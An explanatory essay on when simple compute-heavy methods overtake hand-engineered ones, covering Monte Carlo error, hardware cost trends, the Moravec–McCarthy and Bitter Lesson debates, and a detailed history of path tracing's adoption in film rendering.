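# When brute-force computing beats cleverer algorithms, and what the record implies for AI progress

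## What brute force means, and why cheaper computing favours it

In computing, brute force means solving a problem by running a simple procedure very many times, using little knowledge of the problem's structure. For example, a program can open a combination lock by trying every combination. The performance of a hand-engineered method instead depends on knowledge or approximations that people built in for the particular problem, such as a chess program's rules about pawns.

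In film rendering, chess and speech recognition, simple methods that used a lot of computation displaced more elaborate ones. In codebreaking and industrial optimisation, better algorithms have often contributed as much to progress as faster machines, or more. This record matters for artificial intelligence because AI developers have drawn on both more computation and better algorithms, and it is unclear how far one could make up for a shortage of the other.

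### What an algorithm costs

An algorithm is a finite sequence of well-defined instructions for solving a problem. The amount of work it does is the number of elementary steps it takes, such as additions, comparisons and reads from memory. For numerical work, people usually count floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single sums or multiplications on numbers with a fractional part. "Compute" is the common shorthand for the total number of operations. The most important property of this count is how fast it grows as the problem gets bigger.

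David Hanson (1996), teaching introductory computer science at Princeton, showed this with a small task. Given a list of N positive and negative numbers, a program must find the run of adjacent numbers with the largest sum. The brute-force program tries every starting point with every end point and adds up the numbers between them, which takes about N³ steps. Keeping a running total cuts this to about N². A "divide and conquer" program repeatedly splits the list in half and needs about N log N steps. The best program goes through the list once, which takes about N steps.

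| Steps grow as | N = 1,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| N³ | 17 minutes | 300 centuries |
| N² | 1 second | 11 days |
| N log N | 0.01 seconds | 20 seconds |
| N | 0.001 seconds | 1 second |

These times work out at roughly a microsecond per step. Faster hardware does not make up for a difference in growth rates this large. On a computer a million times faster, the N³ program would still take about 11 days to process a million items, down from 300 centuries, while the one-pass program would take a second on the old machine.

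Growth rates leave out the constant factor, the fixed number that multiplies the formula. If one method takes 1,000 × N steps and another takes N², the second is faster on every list shorter than 1,000 items. The Schönhage–Strassen method for multiplying whole numbers, from 1971, has a better growth rate than older methods, but it overtakes them only for numbers of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 digits or more. Computer scientists use the term "galactic algorithms" for methods whose advantage begins at sizes that never occur in practice. The best method therefore depends on the size of the job, and the size of job that people can run depends on the hardware.

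### Why hardware changes the ranking

The price of computing has fallen since the first electronic computers. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated that computation per dollar rose a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, with capacity doubling about every two years after the war and faster from the 1980s. For AI chips, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that performance per dollar has grown about 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years (90% interval 1.4 to 2.3). The estimate uses peak speeds from specification sheets, which real programs seldom reach, and the growth has been uneven. An older Epoch AI comparison lists a doubling time of 2.32 years for ordinary processors, so two years per doubling is a fair round number.

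If computers run every step a thousand times faster, every program finishes a given job in a thousandth of the time, so the programs' ranking by speed stays the same. Their ranking by the quality of their answers can change. A program with a fixed approximation built in gives the same answer sooner, while one that improves with more steps can use the time saved to find a better answer.

Hardware improvements have also lowered the cost of some steps more than others. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) describes graphics processing units (GPUs) as specialised chips that can perform many calculations simultaneously. They suit parallelisable work, which splits into parts that run at the same time with little communication between them. Brute-force methods are often parallelisable, since testing one key or random sample does not have to wait for the result of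 another. Clever methods more often choose each step based on the result of the last, so GPUs help them less.

According to Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), most of the algorithmic parts of deep neural networks had existed for decades before the field took the networks seriously. They needed huge numbers of matrix multiplications, which the ordinary processors of the time did badly, and they flourished only after researchers turned to graphics chips (GPUs). Hooker contrasts a 2012 Google paper that used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats with a paper a year later that did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs. She uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available machines and software, whether or not it is the better idea. Every case in which brute force won therefore needs careful interpretation, because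 the method may have won by suiting the chips available at the time. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about generative AI, where hardware built around the Transformer, the standard design for language models, could hold back alternatives that might prove better in the long run.

Running time also depends on how quickly data reaches the arithmetic units. Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Memory Wall*, estimate that over 20 years the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware rose 60,000-fold, while the rate at which main memory delivers data rose 100-fold and the rate between chips 30-fold. Two programs with equal FLOP counts can therefore have very different running times, depending on their arithmetic intensity, the number of operations they perform per byte loaded. The language models BERT-Base and GPT-2 have nearly the same size and operation count, but GPT-2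 took far longer on the same Intel processor. It generates words one at a time, loading data from memory repeatedly and doing little arithmetic each time, whereas BERT handles all the words of a text together. The test ran one text at a time, and handling many at once would narrow the gap. *AI+HW 2035* (2026) treats the memory wall, the lag of data delivery behind arithmetic speed, as a standing problem, and adds that delay, bandwidth and coordination between chips become dominant once a model runs across many of them.

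When memory is slow, repeating a calculation is sometimes more efficient than storing its result. Engineers training a network can store every intermediate value, or discard most of them and recompute them later. Gholami and colleagues report that recomputing can cut memory use by up to a factor of five for only 20% more arithmetic. Schemes that save arithmetic by looking up stored results have therefore lost some of their advantage, though slow memory also hampers brute-force methods that keep moving data around.

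### Monte Carlo estimation and the square-root rule

Much brute-force computing uses Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a quantity by averaging many random samples. A surveyor could estimate a lake's average depth by measuring it at random points and taking the mean. Path tracing, now the main technique in film rendering, estimates the light reaching each pixel by averaging over many random light paths.

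The error follows a simple rule. Let σ (the standard deviation) be the typical distance between one sample and the true average. The variance of one sample is σ², and variances of independent samples add, so the sum of n samples has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n, to get the average, divides the variance by n² and leaves σ²/n. The typical error is the square root of that:

error ≈ σ / √n

Halving the error takes four times as many samples, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. This is slow, and on an easy one-dimensional problem almost any textbook method does better.

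The formula leaves out the number of dimensions, which is the number of quantities that vary at once. A regular grid with ten points along each of 20 axes needs 10²⁰ evaluations. *Monte Carlo Integration with Subtraction* (2012) shows that a grid method's error generally shrinks as N^(−k/d), where N is the number of points, d is the number of dimensions and k is a small number that depends on the rule. Random sampling therefore has the smaller error, for large N, once d exceeds 2k. For Simpson's rule, a standard grid method with k = 4, that means nine dimensions or more. Sampling also makes no demanding assumptions about the function, as *Voronoi integration of the rendering equation* (2025) notes, and the samples can be computed in parallel.

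Taking more samples reduces the error called noise but doesn't remove the error called bias. A hand-built approximation typically gives an answer with little or no noise but some bias, while a plain Monte Carlo method gives a noisy answer with no bias.

Cleverer sampling can still reduce the noise. The σ in the formula depends on where the samples go. Importance sampling sends more of them to the regions that contribute most, then reweights the results to keep the average correct. *Aspects of the dilute Glasma* (2025), a work of theoretical physics, explains that this reduces the error without more computing time but requires some knowledge of the function. Random points also clump, so some regions count too heavily. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods spread the points more evenly, and *Monte Carlo Simulation Techniques* (2020) lists them as another way to reduce the error. In *Introduction to Monte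 Carlo methods*, Stefan Weinzierl writes that knowing more about a specific problem improves the chance of finding an efficient algorithm for it.

### A worked crossover

In an invented example, a clever approximation uses 1 unit of compute and has an error of 5%, all of it bias, so more compute doesn't reduce it. A simple sampler has no bias and an error of 100%/√n when it uses n units. A better sampler uses some knowledge of the problem to halve the noise at every n, so its error is 50%/√n. A fixed budget buys 1 unit today, and the amount it buys doubles every two years.

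| Units the budget buys | Years from now | Approximation | Simple sampler | Better sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 100% | 50% |
| 25 | 9.3 | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| 100 | 13.3 | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| 400 | 17.3 | 5% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 1,600 | 21.3 | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% |

The simple sampler catches up at n = 400, because 100%/√400 = 5%. This is the crossover point, the amount of compute above which the simpler method gives the better result. Reaching it takes about 8.6 doublings (log₂ 400), or roughly 17 years. The better sampler catches up at n = 100, after about 6.6 doublings, or roughly 13 years.

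Halving the noise therefore had the same effect as quadrupling the compute, or waiting four years. Insight and compute can substitute for each other even within the "simple" method, so crediting the sampler's win to hardware alone would leave out the four years gained from a person's idea. Improving the approximation has the opposite effect. If its bias falls from 5% to 2.5%, the simple sampler needs 1,600 units to catch up, and the crossover comes four years later. Engineers who keep finding such improvements can keep the approximation ahead of brute force for a long time, though each further four-year delay requires halving the bias again.

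The dates are uncertain. If each doubling takes 1.7 years, as Epoch AI estimates, the simple sampler catches up after about 15 years, but the ends of the estimate's range give 12 and 20 years.

### Three ways to win

At the crossover, the sampler still costs 400 times as much as the approximation for the same 5% error. That ratio will not change as hardware gets cheaper, because both costs fall by the same proportion. "Brute force won" can therefore mean different things, and does not always mean that brute force became the cheaper way to reach a given accuracy.

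A method can win by reaching the same quality with less computing, as the one-pass program did with the list of numbers. The sampler never does this at 5% error. It wins by producing higher quality with more computing, which matters only if somebody wants the extra quality and has the computing to get it. A customer who is satisfied with 5% error, or who needs the answer quickly, is better off keeping the approximation.

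Brute force can also win by saving human labour, because a simple method may take fewer people to write, adjust and repair, even when it wastes machine time. Moravec similarly argued that a universal computer may use ten or more times the resources of one built for a single task, but its owner can reprogram it when the task changes, whereas the specialised machine has to be replaced. As wages rise and computing gets cheaper, this kind of waste becomes easier to justify.

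### Moravec's argument from raw power

Hans Moravec made the first well-known case for brute force in AI in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), and human labour was central to his argument. He claimed that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known and lacked only a fast enough machine. Researchers, he argued, were instead spending their effort searching for methods that needed less computation, sometimes with no evidence that any existed. He compared this with designing the perfect aeroplane from first principles. With a strong enough engine, he wrote, anything will fly, and aircraft are easier to refine once clumsy ones are in the air.

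He based his estimate of the shortfall on human vision, which he thought applies about a thousand simple operations to a million-point image ten times a second. A PDP-10, the standard research computer of the day, needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was too slow by a factor of 1.6 million.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, answered within weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He called the claim about known brute-force solutions "simply false" and used Moravec's own figures to argue that if the solution were known, somebody could demonstrate it slowly. By those figures, a PDP-10 could process one image completely in 160,000 seconds, a little under two days, and a newer model could do it in about nine hours. McCarthy doubted that the ideas of the time would reach human-level intelligence even with a billion times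 the power, though he granted that the shortest path might well include Moravec's million-fold increase.

McCarthy had the stronger logical argument, because faster hardware speeds up a known method but cannot supply a missing one. Moravec replied from experience in a 1998 article. He wrote that general computer power had grown a hundred-thousandfold from 1960 to 1990, while the machines available to individual AI programs stayed near one million instructions per second (1 MIPS), and progress was correspondingly poor. At 1 MIPS, the best results came from finely hand-crafted programs. By 100 MIPS, programs had too many parameters for a programmer to set, and learning algorithms set them better. Programs that read printed text followed this course. Around 10 MIPS they used hand-built detectors for parts of letters, and past 100 MIPS versions appeared that learned typefaces from examples. Moravec's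 account describes a crossover from hand-crafting to learning in a real field, but it is one man's reading of the history, and he did not try to separate the effect of faster machines from that of better learning algorithms over the same years.

### What Sutton claimed

*The Bitter Lesson*, by Rich Sutton (2019), is the best-known version of the argument. Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that draw on computation are "ultimately the most effective", and by a large margin. He attributes this to the exponentially falling cost of a unit of computation. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power were fixed, which would make human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical project, far more computation becomes available.

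He names two kinds of method that can make use of more computing power. Search examines many possible moves or solutions and keeps the best. Learning sets a program's parameters automatically, from data or from the program's own play. He sees the same pattern in chess, Go, speech and vision: researchers build in what they know, which helps at first, but the gains level off and the built-in knowledge even hinders progress, and the breakthrough comes from search and learning at larger scale.

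Algorithms still matter in Sutton's argument. Search and learning are algorithms that somebody had to invent, and he wants more of that kind. He calls them "meta-methods", meaning procedures that discover the structure of a domain so that people don't have to write it in. He also says that using human knowledge and using computation "need not run counter to each other". In his view, they conflict in practice because researchers who spend time on one have less time for the other, and because built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method and make it harder to scale.

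The crossover example suggests a refinement that Sutton does not spell out. Both the approximation and the better sampler contain human knowledge, but his warning fits the approximation much better. The knowledge in the approximation keeps the error from falling below 5%, however much compute is used, while the knowledge in the sampler makes each unit of compute more effective without limiting how far the error can fall. Critics of Sutton have pointed out that successful neural networks also contain built-in structure.

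Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, objected that the word "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred, which gives little guidance about what to build now. He guessed, admitting he had no evidence, that a modern-style self-taught chess program would have lost in 1997 to IBM's Deep Blue, which combined massive search with extensive expert knowledge. He also noted that nobody builds operating systems by deep learning, and that human insight has brought more progress in factoring large numbers than better hardware has. His objection doesn't refute Sutton's long-run claim, but it matters to anyone with a deadline. In the example above, after five years of doubling, the simple sampler would have an error of about 42% on the same budget, compared with 5% for the approximation.

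## How path tracing replaced hand-built approximations in film

Film rendering went through a crossover of this kind. A renderer is the program that turns a description of a scene (its shapes, materials, lights and camera) into an image. Pharr (2018) recounts in *Guest Editor's Introduction* that from the late 1980s until a few years after 2000, film studios relied almost entirely on one renderer, Pixar's RenderMan, and one approximate method, Reyes. By 2018, the five major film renderers he introduces all used path tracing, a Monte Carlo method that graphics researchers had known since 1986 but long thought too slow for films.

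A renderer has to compute several hundred billion colours for a 90-minute film, which has 130,000 frames of about two million pixels each (Christensen and Jarosz, 2016, *The Path to Path-Traced Movies*). Much of the difficulty comes from indirect light, which bounces off other surfaces before it reaches the camera. A white carpet beside a red wall looks pink, for example, because the wall reflects red light onto it.

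### The rendering equation

In 1986 the graphics researcher Jim Kajiya published a single equation that covers both direct and indirect light. In the form people now usually write it, it gives the light leaving one point on a surface:

Lₒ(x, ωₒ) = Lₑ(x, ωₒ) + ∫ f(x, ωᵢ, ωₒ) Lᵢ(x, ωᵢ) cos θᵢ dωᵢ

- x is the point on the surface, and ωₒ is the direction from it towards the viewer.
- Lₒ is the light that leaves x in that direction, which is the quantity the renderer wants.
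- Lₑ is the light that the surface gives off by itself. It is zero unless the surface is a lamp or something else that glows.
- ωᵢ is a direction from which light arrives, and Lᵢ is the amount arriving from there.
- f is the reflectance function, which describes the material. It gives the share of light from ωᵢ that the surface sends on towards ωₒ. For a mirror it is zero in all but one direction, and for matte paint it is nearly the same in all of them.
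- θᵢ is the angle between the arriving light and a line standing straight up from the surface. The cosine accounts for slanting light, which spreads over a larger area and so lights each part of it less.
- ∫ … dωᵢ adds up the contributions from every direction above the surface.

The equation is hard to solve because Lᵢ is unknown too. The light that reaches the carpet from the wall is the light leaving the wall, so the renderer must also solve the equation at the wall, where the result depends on light from the ceiling. Each bounce adds two dimensions because a direction takes two angles to specify. A path with ten bounces therefore has 20 dimensions, far too many to sample on a regular grid.

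Physicists had already met this problem in the 1940s, when they used Monte Carlo simulation to follow neutrons through bombs and reactors. The same mathematics describes photons, and Kajiya's paper brought the method into computer graphics under the name "path tracing".

### Following one light path

Christensen and Jarosz illustrate the procedure with a small room that contains a chrome teapot and a glass one. One path goes as follows:

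1. **Camera ray.** The renderer sends a ray from the camera through a pixel and finds the first surface it meets, the chrome teapot. Chrome acts as a mirror, so a new ray leaves in the mirror direction.
2. **Hit point.** The new ray meets the red wall, which is matte. The renderer looks up the wall's colour and reflectance function at that point.
3. **Shadow ray.** The renderer picks a random point on one of the lamps and sends a ray to it. If nothing blocks the ray, the lamp's light, multiplied by the wall's reflectance, goes into the pixel's total.
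4. **Random bounce.** The renderer picks a random direction in which to leave the wall, and the ray meets the ceiling. A second shadow ray measures the lamp's light there. That light reaches the camera only by way of the wall, so it picks up the wall's red colour.
5. **Random termination.** Light could go on bouncing forever, so at each bounce the renderer may end the path at random, a technique called Russian roulette. If half of the paths end at some point, the renderer doubles the contribution of the other half, which keeps the average correct.

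Path tracing reproduces the blur of a real camera without a separate method. Each camera ray gets a random moment while the shutter is open, which produces motion blur, and a random starting point on the lens, which puts near or distant objects out of focus.

The renderer averages many such paths, called samples, for each pixel. By the square-root rule, halving the noise requires four times as many samples. If 16 samples per pixel leave 10% noise, reaching 5% requires 64 and reaching 1% requires 1,600. At 1,600 samples per pixel, one frame of two million pixels requires 3.2 billion paths.

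Path tracing was impractical for film in the 1980s. Pharr compares Kajiya's 1985 path-traced image to a Reyes image from 1987. Kajiya's picture of a few simple objects took 7 hours at 256 × 256 pixels. The Reyes picture took 6 hours 27 minutes, with 12 times as many pixels and far more detail. Path tracing also needs the whole scene in memory, because a ray may hit any part of it, and in mid-1985 a gigabyte of memory cost about $500,000. Kajiya's image had soft shadows and indirect light that nobody had rendered before, but studios needed detailed scenes more than accurate lighting.

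### What the studios used instead

Reyes is a form of rasterisation, which takes each surface and projects it onto the pixels it covers. A path tracer instead starts from a pixel and searches for the surface behind it. Reyes cuts a surface into patches and each patch into a grid of "micropolygons" about the size of a pixel. It computes a colour at the corners of each micropolygon, then checks at 16 or more points per pixel which micropolygon is in front.

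Reyes avoids most of the heavy work of computing colours by doing it about once per pixel and reusing the result for all the visibility checks. It also smears the same colours across neighbouring pixels to imitate motion blur, which causes small errors that viewers rarely notice. Because it renders the image one tile at a time and deletes geometry it has finished with, it needs little memory. Christensen, Fong and colleagues (2018) write in *RenderMan* that this low memory use made it possible to model the scales and wrinkles of the dinosaurs in *Jurassic Park* as real geometry.

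Reyes by itself can't trace a ray from a surface to a lamp, so shadows needed a workaround called a shadow map. The renderer first draws the scene from the lamp's position and records the distance to the nearest surface in each direction. Any point farther away than the recorded distance is in shadow. Each lamp needs an extra rendering pass, which becomes awkward with hundreds of lamps, and soft-edged shadows need special tricks. For reflections, renderers used reflection maps, which are pictures of the surroundings that the renderer looks up in the mirror direction. These worked well for the liquid-metal robot in *Terminator 2*, but they can't show an object reflecting parts of itself.

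Artists imitated indirect light by placing extra lamps by hand. To reproduce the pink tint that a red wall casts on a carpet, an artist would put a weak red "bounce light" near the wall. This took little computation, but it required an expert eye and a lot of time, and moving the wall meant adjusting the lamp as well.

Engineers then spent years trying to automate indirect light without paying for full path tracing:

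- **Irradiance caching** sends out many rays from a limited number of points, stores the light found at each, and interpolates between them where a rule of thumb indicates that this is safe. It saves rays because indirect light usually changes slowly across a surface. It costs memory, since every copy of an object needs its own stored values.
- **Photon mapping** starts at the lamps. It sends out simulated particles of light, records where they land, and estimates the brightness of a spot from how densely they have landed around it. It handles light focused through glass well, but it leaves blotches and tends to make surfaces too dark near their edges. Users also had to decide how many particles to send out, how many to average and how many extra rays to trace. Christensen and Jarosz guess that this tuning is why film studios used the method only for special effects, such as a whisky glass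 in *Final Fantasy*.
- **Point-based global illumination** first covers every surface with coloured points that record its direct light, and groups distant points into clusters. To find the indirect light at some spot, the renderer draws the surrounding points and clusters onto a tiny image, for instance a cube with 12 × 12 pixels on each side, and adds up the colours. The method is fast, sparing with memory and free of noise. In exchange, the studio has to generate and look after files of points before rendering can start, and too few points leave visible artefacts.

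The point-based method was the most successful of the three, and studios used it in more than sixty films, including *Up*. According to Christensen and colleagues, users eventually tired of the preparatory passes and the files.

### From Bunny to Finding Dory

| Year | Film | How the studio computed light |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | *Toy Story* | Reyes with shadow and reflection maps |
| 1998 | *Bunny* (short) | Path tracing, in an early demonstration at film quality |
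| 1998 | *A Bug's Life* | Reyes, with traced rays for a glass bottle in two shots |
| 2004 | *Shrek 2* | Stored direct light and one traced bounce |
| 2006 | *Cars* | Reyes with traced reflections and shadows |
| 2006 | *Monster House* | Path tracing, for the first time in a full-length film |
| 2009 | *Up* | Point-based indirect light |
| 2013 | *Monsters University* | Reyes with traced and cached indirect light |
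| 2014 | *Big Hero 6* | Path tracing, with Disney's Hyperion renderer |
| 2016 | *Finding Dory* | Path tracing, with a rewritten RenderMan |

Pixar decided against replacing Reyes with traced camera rays for *Cars*, because tracing produced noisier blurred images and needed more computation for colours. The makers of *Monster House*, released the same year, did trace camera rays, using a renderer called Arnold. They left out motion blur, both to avoid noise and to make the characters look like stop-motion puppets, and added the out-of-focus effect afterwards. A studio that could accept those limits was therefore able to switch to path tracing ten years before Pixar did.

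For a long time, Arnold was the only path tracer fit for film production, and its developers later called it "A Brute-Force Production Path Tracer" in the title of a paper. Sony used its own version of Arnold for all of its films from 2008, and the visual-effects company Weta Digital switched to path tracing with *Dawn of the Planet of the Apes* in 2014. Keller, Fascione and colleagues called their 2015 conference course *The Path-Tracing Revolution in the Movie Industry*. Christensen and Jarosz think the change was closer to a steady evolution for the industry as a whole, since each hybrid of Reyes and ray tracing delayed the need for a full switch.

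### How much came from faster machines

Faster computers explain much of the change. Kajiya's image would have taken about 30 times as long to render at film resolution, or roughly 214 hours a frame. If computing power doubles every two years, a 2006 machine would be about a thousand times faster and would finish the frame in about 13 minutes. By that rough estimate, faster hardware alone would have made his scene practical to render by the time of *Monster House*.

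His scene was very simple, but film scenes kept growing. For *Coco* (2017), Christensen and colleagues report 10 to 100 million objects in many scenes and an average of 35 gigabytes of memory per frame. That much memory would have cost $17.5 million at 1985 prices and less than $7,000 in 2005, when a gigabyte cost less than $200. According to "The Future" in *Physically Based Rendering*, a standard textbook, the extra computing power of the past two decades likewise went into more complex scenes and more accurate light rather than into rendering the old scenes faster.

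Processors also changed in a way that suited path tracing. Pixar's engineers found it hard to run Reyes efficiently on more than 16 threads, but they were tuning the new path tracer for machines with 44 to 72 cores. This fits Hooker's idea of a hardware lottery. But Christensen and colleagues call it a myth that path tracing runs in parallel without effort. It does so only if all the data fits in memory and is ready to use, and film scenes normally meet neither condition.

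People had to devise several techniques to keep the data manageable. One was to track how wide a ray has become by the time it reaches a surface. A wide ray covers a large patch, so the renderer can read a coarse version of the texture (the image that gives the surface its detail) and leave the fine one on disk. Pharr writes that this technique let renderers handle a whole scene with only a few gigabytes of texture in memory.

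Path tracers can also store an object once and place many copies of it in a scene. Reyes gained little from this because each copy had different lighting and so needed its own stored colours. In the short film *Piper*, Pixar filled a beach with millions of grains of sand copied from a small set of models. Christensen and Jarosz write that typical film scenes would not fit in memory without such copying.

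### Better sampling

The biggest algorithmic gains came from choosing the samples well. In importance sampling, the renderer picks a direction with probability density p, measures the light f arriving along it, scaled by the material's reflectance, and counts the sample as f/p. Dividing by p keeps the average correct. The noise is low if p is large wherever f is large. If f is large where p is small, a rare sample gets a huge value and leaves a stray bright pixel, which rendering engineers call a firefly.

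A renderer can choose directions in two natural ways. It can follow the material's reflectance function, which suits polished metal facing a large lamp, because the metal reflects light to the camera from only a narrow range of directions. Or it can aim at the light source, which suits a matte wall lit by a small bulb that random bounces would nearly always miss. Film scenes contain both situations, often in the same frame.

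In 1995, Eric Veach and Leonidas Guibas combined the two strategies in a technique called multiple importance sampling. The renderer takes one sample by each strategy. In the simplest version, it counts every sample as f/(p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the densities with which the two strategies would have chosen that direction. Suppose f is 1 for a direction that the reflectance strategy rarely picks (p₁ = 0.01) and the lamp strategy often picks (p₂ = 1). Used alone, the reflectance strategy would count a sample in that direction as 1/0.01 = 100, producing a firefly. The combined rule counts it as 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The average is still correct because the two strategies' expected contributions from each direction add up to f.

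Spacing the samples evenly also helps, and on easy problems the error then falls faster than under the square-root rule. Christensen and colleagues tested several patterns by estimating the area of a disk. With the best patterns, the error shrank roughly as N^(−0.75), so cutting it to a tenth takes about 22 times as many samples, compared with 100 times for purely random points. For smooth functions, the error shrank as N^(−1.5), so the same reduction takes only about five times as many. These rates hold in two dimensions. For some pairs of dimensions deeper in a long path, a standard pattern did no better than random points, and no known pattern was good in all dimensions at once.

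Christensen and Jarosz write that efficient sampling reduces noise by orders of magnitude. With plain random sampling, cutting noise tenfold takes a hundred times as many samples, or about 13 years of hardware progress at one doubling every two years. If they were measuring noise by its variance, it takes ten times as many samples, or about seven years. Either way, a studio that relied on faster machines and plain random sampling would have switched to path tracing much later.

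### Denoising

Under the square-root rule, the last traces of noise take the most computation to remove, so studios stop rendering early and filter out the remaining noise, a step called denoising. The filter in RenderMan replaces each pixel with a weighted average of nearby pixels, giving more weight to those whose surroundings resemble its own.

A filter that used colour alone would blur fine detail, so the renderer also saves each pixel's depth, the direction its surface faces, its texture colour and its motion, which the filter uses to find real edges. The filter divides out the texture before smoothing and multiplies it back afterwards, which smooths the lighting without blurring details such as the pattern on a carpet. It treats matte and shiny reflections separately and uses neighbouring frames to reduce flicker.

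The filter relies on hand-engineered knowledge and brings back some of the bias that path tracing avoids, because an average of neighbouring pixels is not exactly the right colour for any of them. It also had trouble with thin smoke and with glints on car paint or water, which are hard to tell from noise. A frame of *Finding Dory* is therefore a partly finished Monte Carlo estimate cleaned up by an expert-built filter.

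By 2017, researchers had begun training neural networks to remove noise from path-traced images. In one approach, the network learns from pairs of noisy and clean images how much weight to give each neighbouring pixel. Engineers had previously written the rule for setting those weights.

### Labour and speed

Christensen and Jarosz write that path tracing is "not necessarily the fastest method" for final images with indirect light and blur, and they mention that point-based illumination has no noise. Most studios that switched to path tracing had to invest heavily in more computers, but Christensen and Jarosz judge that the saving in working hours outweighed the extra hardware cost.

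They give no figures for either side of that comparison, and Christensen helped build one of the new renderers, so their claim is an informed opinion, not a measurement. Studio practice does support it, though. With path tracing, artists no longer place bounce lights or prepare shadow maps. A preview and a final frame come from the same program and differ only in noise, so an artist can judge the lighting after a few samples and let the same image continue rendering to full quality. Pharr reports that several studios used noisy images to review animation, so that the compute-intensive final rendering might happen only once.

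Pixar also accepted slower rendering in exchange for this convenience. Adding one sample per pixel at a time shows the artist a complete picture early, but the final frame takes 10 to 30% longer than it would if the renderer finished each tile before starting the next. Studios used the slower mode because they valued the artist's time more than the computer's.

Some of the labour moved from lighting scenes to writing materials. Under Reyes, a beginner could soon learn to write a program describing a material. Christensen and colleagues note with regret that the same job now requires knowledge of C++, optics and probability theory. But a studio can reuse a material in many shots, whereas bounce lights needed attention in every scene.

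### Why the more sophisticated methods stayed rare

Clever sampling has helped path tracing a great deal, but the most sophisticated kinds of path tracing have not taken over, even though they are much better on hard scenes. Bidirectional path tracing, for example, starts one path at the camera and another at a lamp, then joins them with shadow rays. Pixar compared it with ordinary path tracing on a scene of a car in a room whose only lamp pointed upwards inside a wall fitting. With ordinary path tracing, paths rarely reached the lamp, and the image still had heavy noise after 2,048 samples per pixel. The bidirectional method completed only 700 samples per pixel in the same time but produced a very clean image.

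In film scenes, tracing paths from the lamps caused a problem with textures. A renderer can safely read a coarse texture for a wide ray from the camera, because the viewer will not see the detail. A path from a lamp may bounce around and then land right in front of the camera, where a coarse texture would show. The renderer therefore has to load fine textures in an unpredictable order, which slows it down badly and cancels part of the method's mathematical advantage.

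Metropolis light transport, another alternative, looks for paths that carry a lot of light and then explores small variations of them. It excels at finding light that enters through a slightly open door. But the brightness of an image can change suddenly when the method finds a new route, and it may find different routes in consecutive frames, which would make a film flicker. It also needs a training phase before it can show the artist anything. In 2016, Christensen and Jarosz wrote that no film production had used it yet.

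Other advanced methods were used more narrowly. For *Finding Dory*, Pixar rendered underwater light patterns in a separate pass, using a technique that combines bidirectional path tracing and photon mapping. Weta's renderer supported a wide range of methods, while the commercial version of Arnold offered only plain path tracing. So the sampling ideas that spread reduced noise everywhere without disrupting the artists' routine. Methods that did best on exceptional scenes, but were less predictable or made data harder to handle, stayed optional.

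### Skin and snow

The same replacement happened on a smaller scale inside path tracers. Light enters skin, wax or snow, scatters many times below the surface and comes out somewhere else, which gives these materials their soft look. Following hundreds of bounces was too slow, so renderers used diffusion formulas that give the average spread of the light directly. The formulas assume a flat surface with effectively endless material below it, so they work tolerably on a cheek but badly on an ear or a thin leg. Some early formulas also made skin look waxy.

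The brute-force alternative treats the inside of the object as a dense fog and follows each path at random until it comes out again. It makes no assumption about shape, so it handles creases, thin parts and loose grains correctly, but it is slower than a formula. Disney used it for the snow monster in *Frozen Fever* (2015), and artists used it for Rachael's skin in *Blade Runner 2049* (2017). Christensen and colleagues found it fairly simple to add to RenderMan. Once brute force had removed the approximation, researchers soon went back to improving the sampler by steering the random paths towards the brightest part of the surface.

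### Film rendering in 2025 and 2026

All five renderers in Pharr's 2018 collection ran on CPUs. GPUs were faster at arithmetic but had too little memory for film scenes. *RenderMan XPU* (Christensen, Fong and colleagues, 2025) describes a new version of RenderMan that Pixar began in 2017. It runs on CPUs, GPUs or both together, and the two share most of the code.

For one test scene, a child's bedroom, the new program was 2.3 times as fast as the old one on the same CPU, 8 times as fast on a GPU, and 9.9 times as fast on both together. The first gain came from software alone and equals about two and a half years of hardware progress at one doubling every two years. Moving to the GPU added a further factor of about 3.5. The two gains are hard to separate fully, because the engineers reorganised the program to suit GPUs and found that the new layout also ran faster on CPUs. For example, they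 sorted rays by position and direction so that neighbouring calculations used the same data.

Memory remained the main limit. Compression cut the geometry of a train station in *Coco* from 21.2 to 6.2 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a GPU with 16 gigabytes of memory, but very large scenes still had to run on CPUs. At the time of the paper, the new renderer also could not choose efficiently among more than a few dozen lights, and one scene in *Coco* has 8 million.

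Pixar nevertheless judged the program ready for final film frames in RenderMan 27. Thacker (2025) reported the full release that November in *Pixar releases RenderMan 27*. The new version added denoising during interactive work and support for multiple GPUs. The older CPU-only path tracer is being phased out, according to Digital Production's *RenderMan 27* (2025).

Other studios have moved less far. Disney's Hyperion was still a processor-based renderer in *Neural Render Proxies for Interactive and Differentiable Lighting* (2026), a research project on neural networks that stand in for the renderer while artists adjust the lights. To collect training data from film scenes, the researchers traced 512 samples per pixel at 960 × 402 pixels, which took about 30 minutes on 32 processor threads. At that rate, a frame of two million pixels would take roughly two and a half hours. This is only a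 rough guide to how long a finished frame takes, because the researchers left out shadow rays. Even so, the estimate is about a third of the time Kajiya's small picture took, for a far larger and more complicated image.

Noise is still the main problem. *Ray Tracing using HIP* (2026) describes reducing it quickly as a major challenge for both films and games. Some researchers now use machine learning to choose or replace the samples, as well as to remove noise from finished images. In *PureLight* (2026), neural networks learned how light leaves complicated lamps, and images with 64 samples per pixel had less noise than ordinary path tracing with one million.

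That comparison counts samples, not time. The prototype required the researchers to switch off an optimisation in their renderer, so the million-sample image of a kitchen took 88 hours instead of 86 minutes. The test scenes were also far smaller than a film's. But *Physically Based Rendering* predicts that new sampling and rendering algorithms will become more important as the growth of hardware speed slows.

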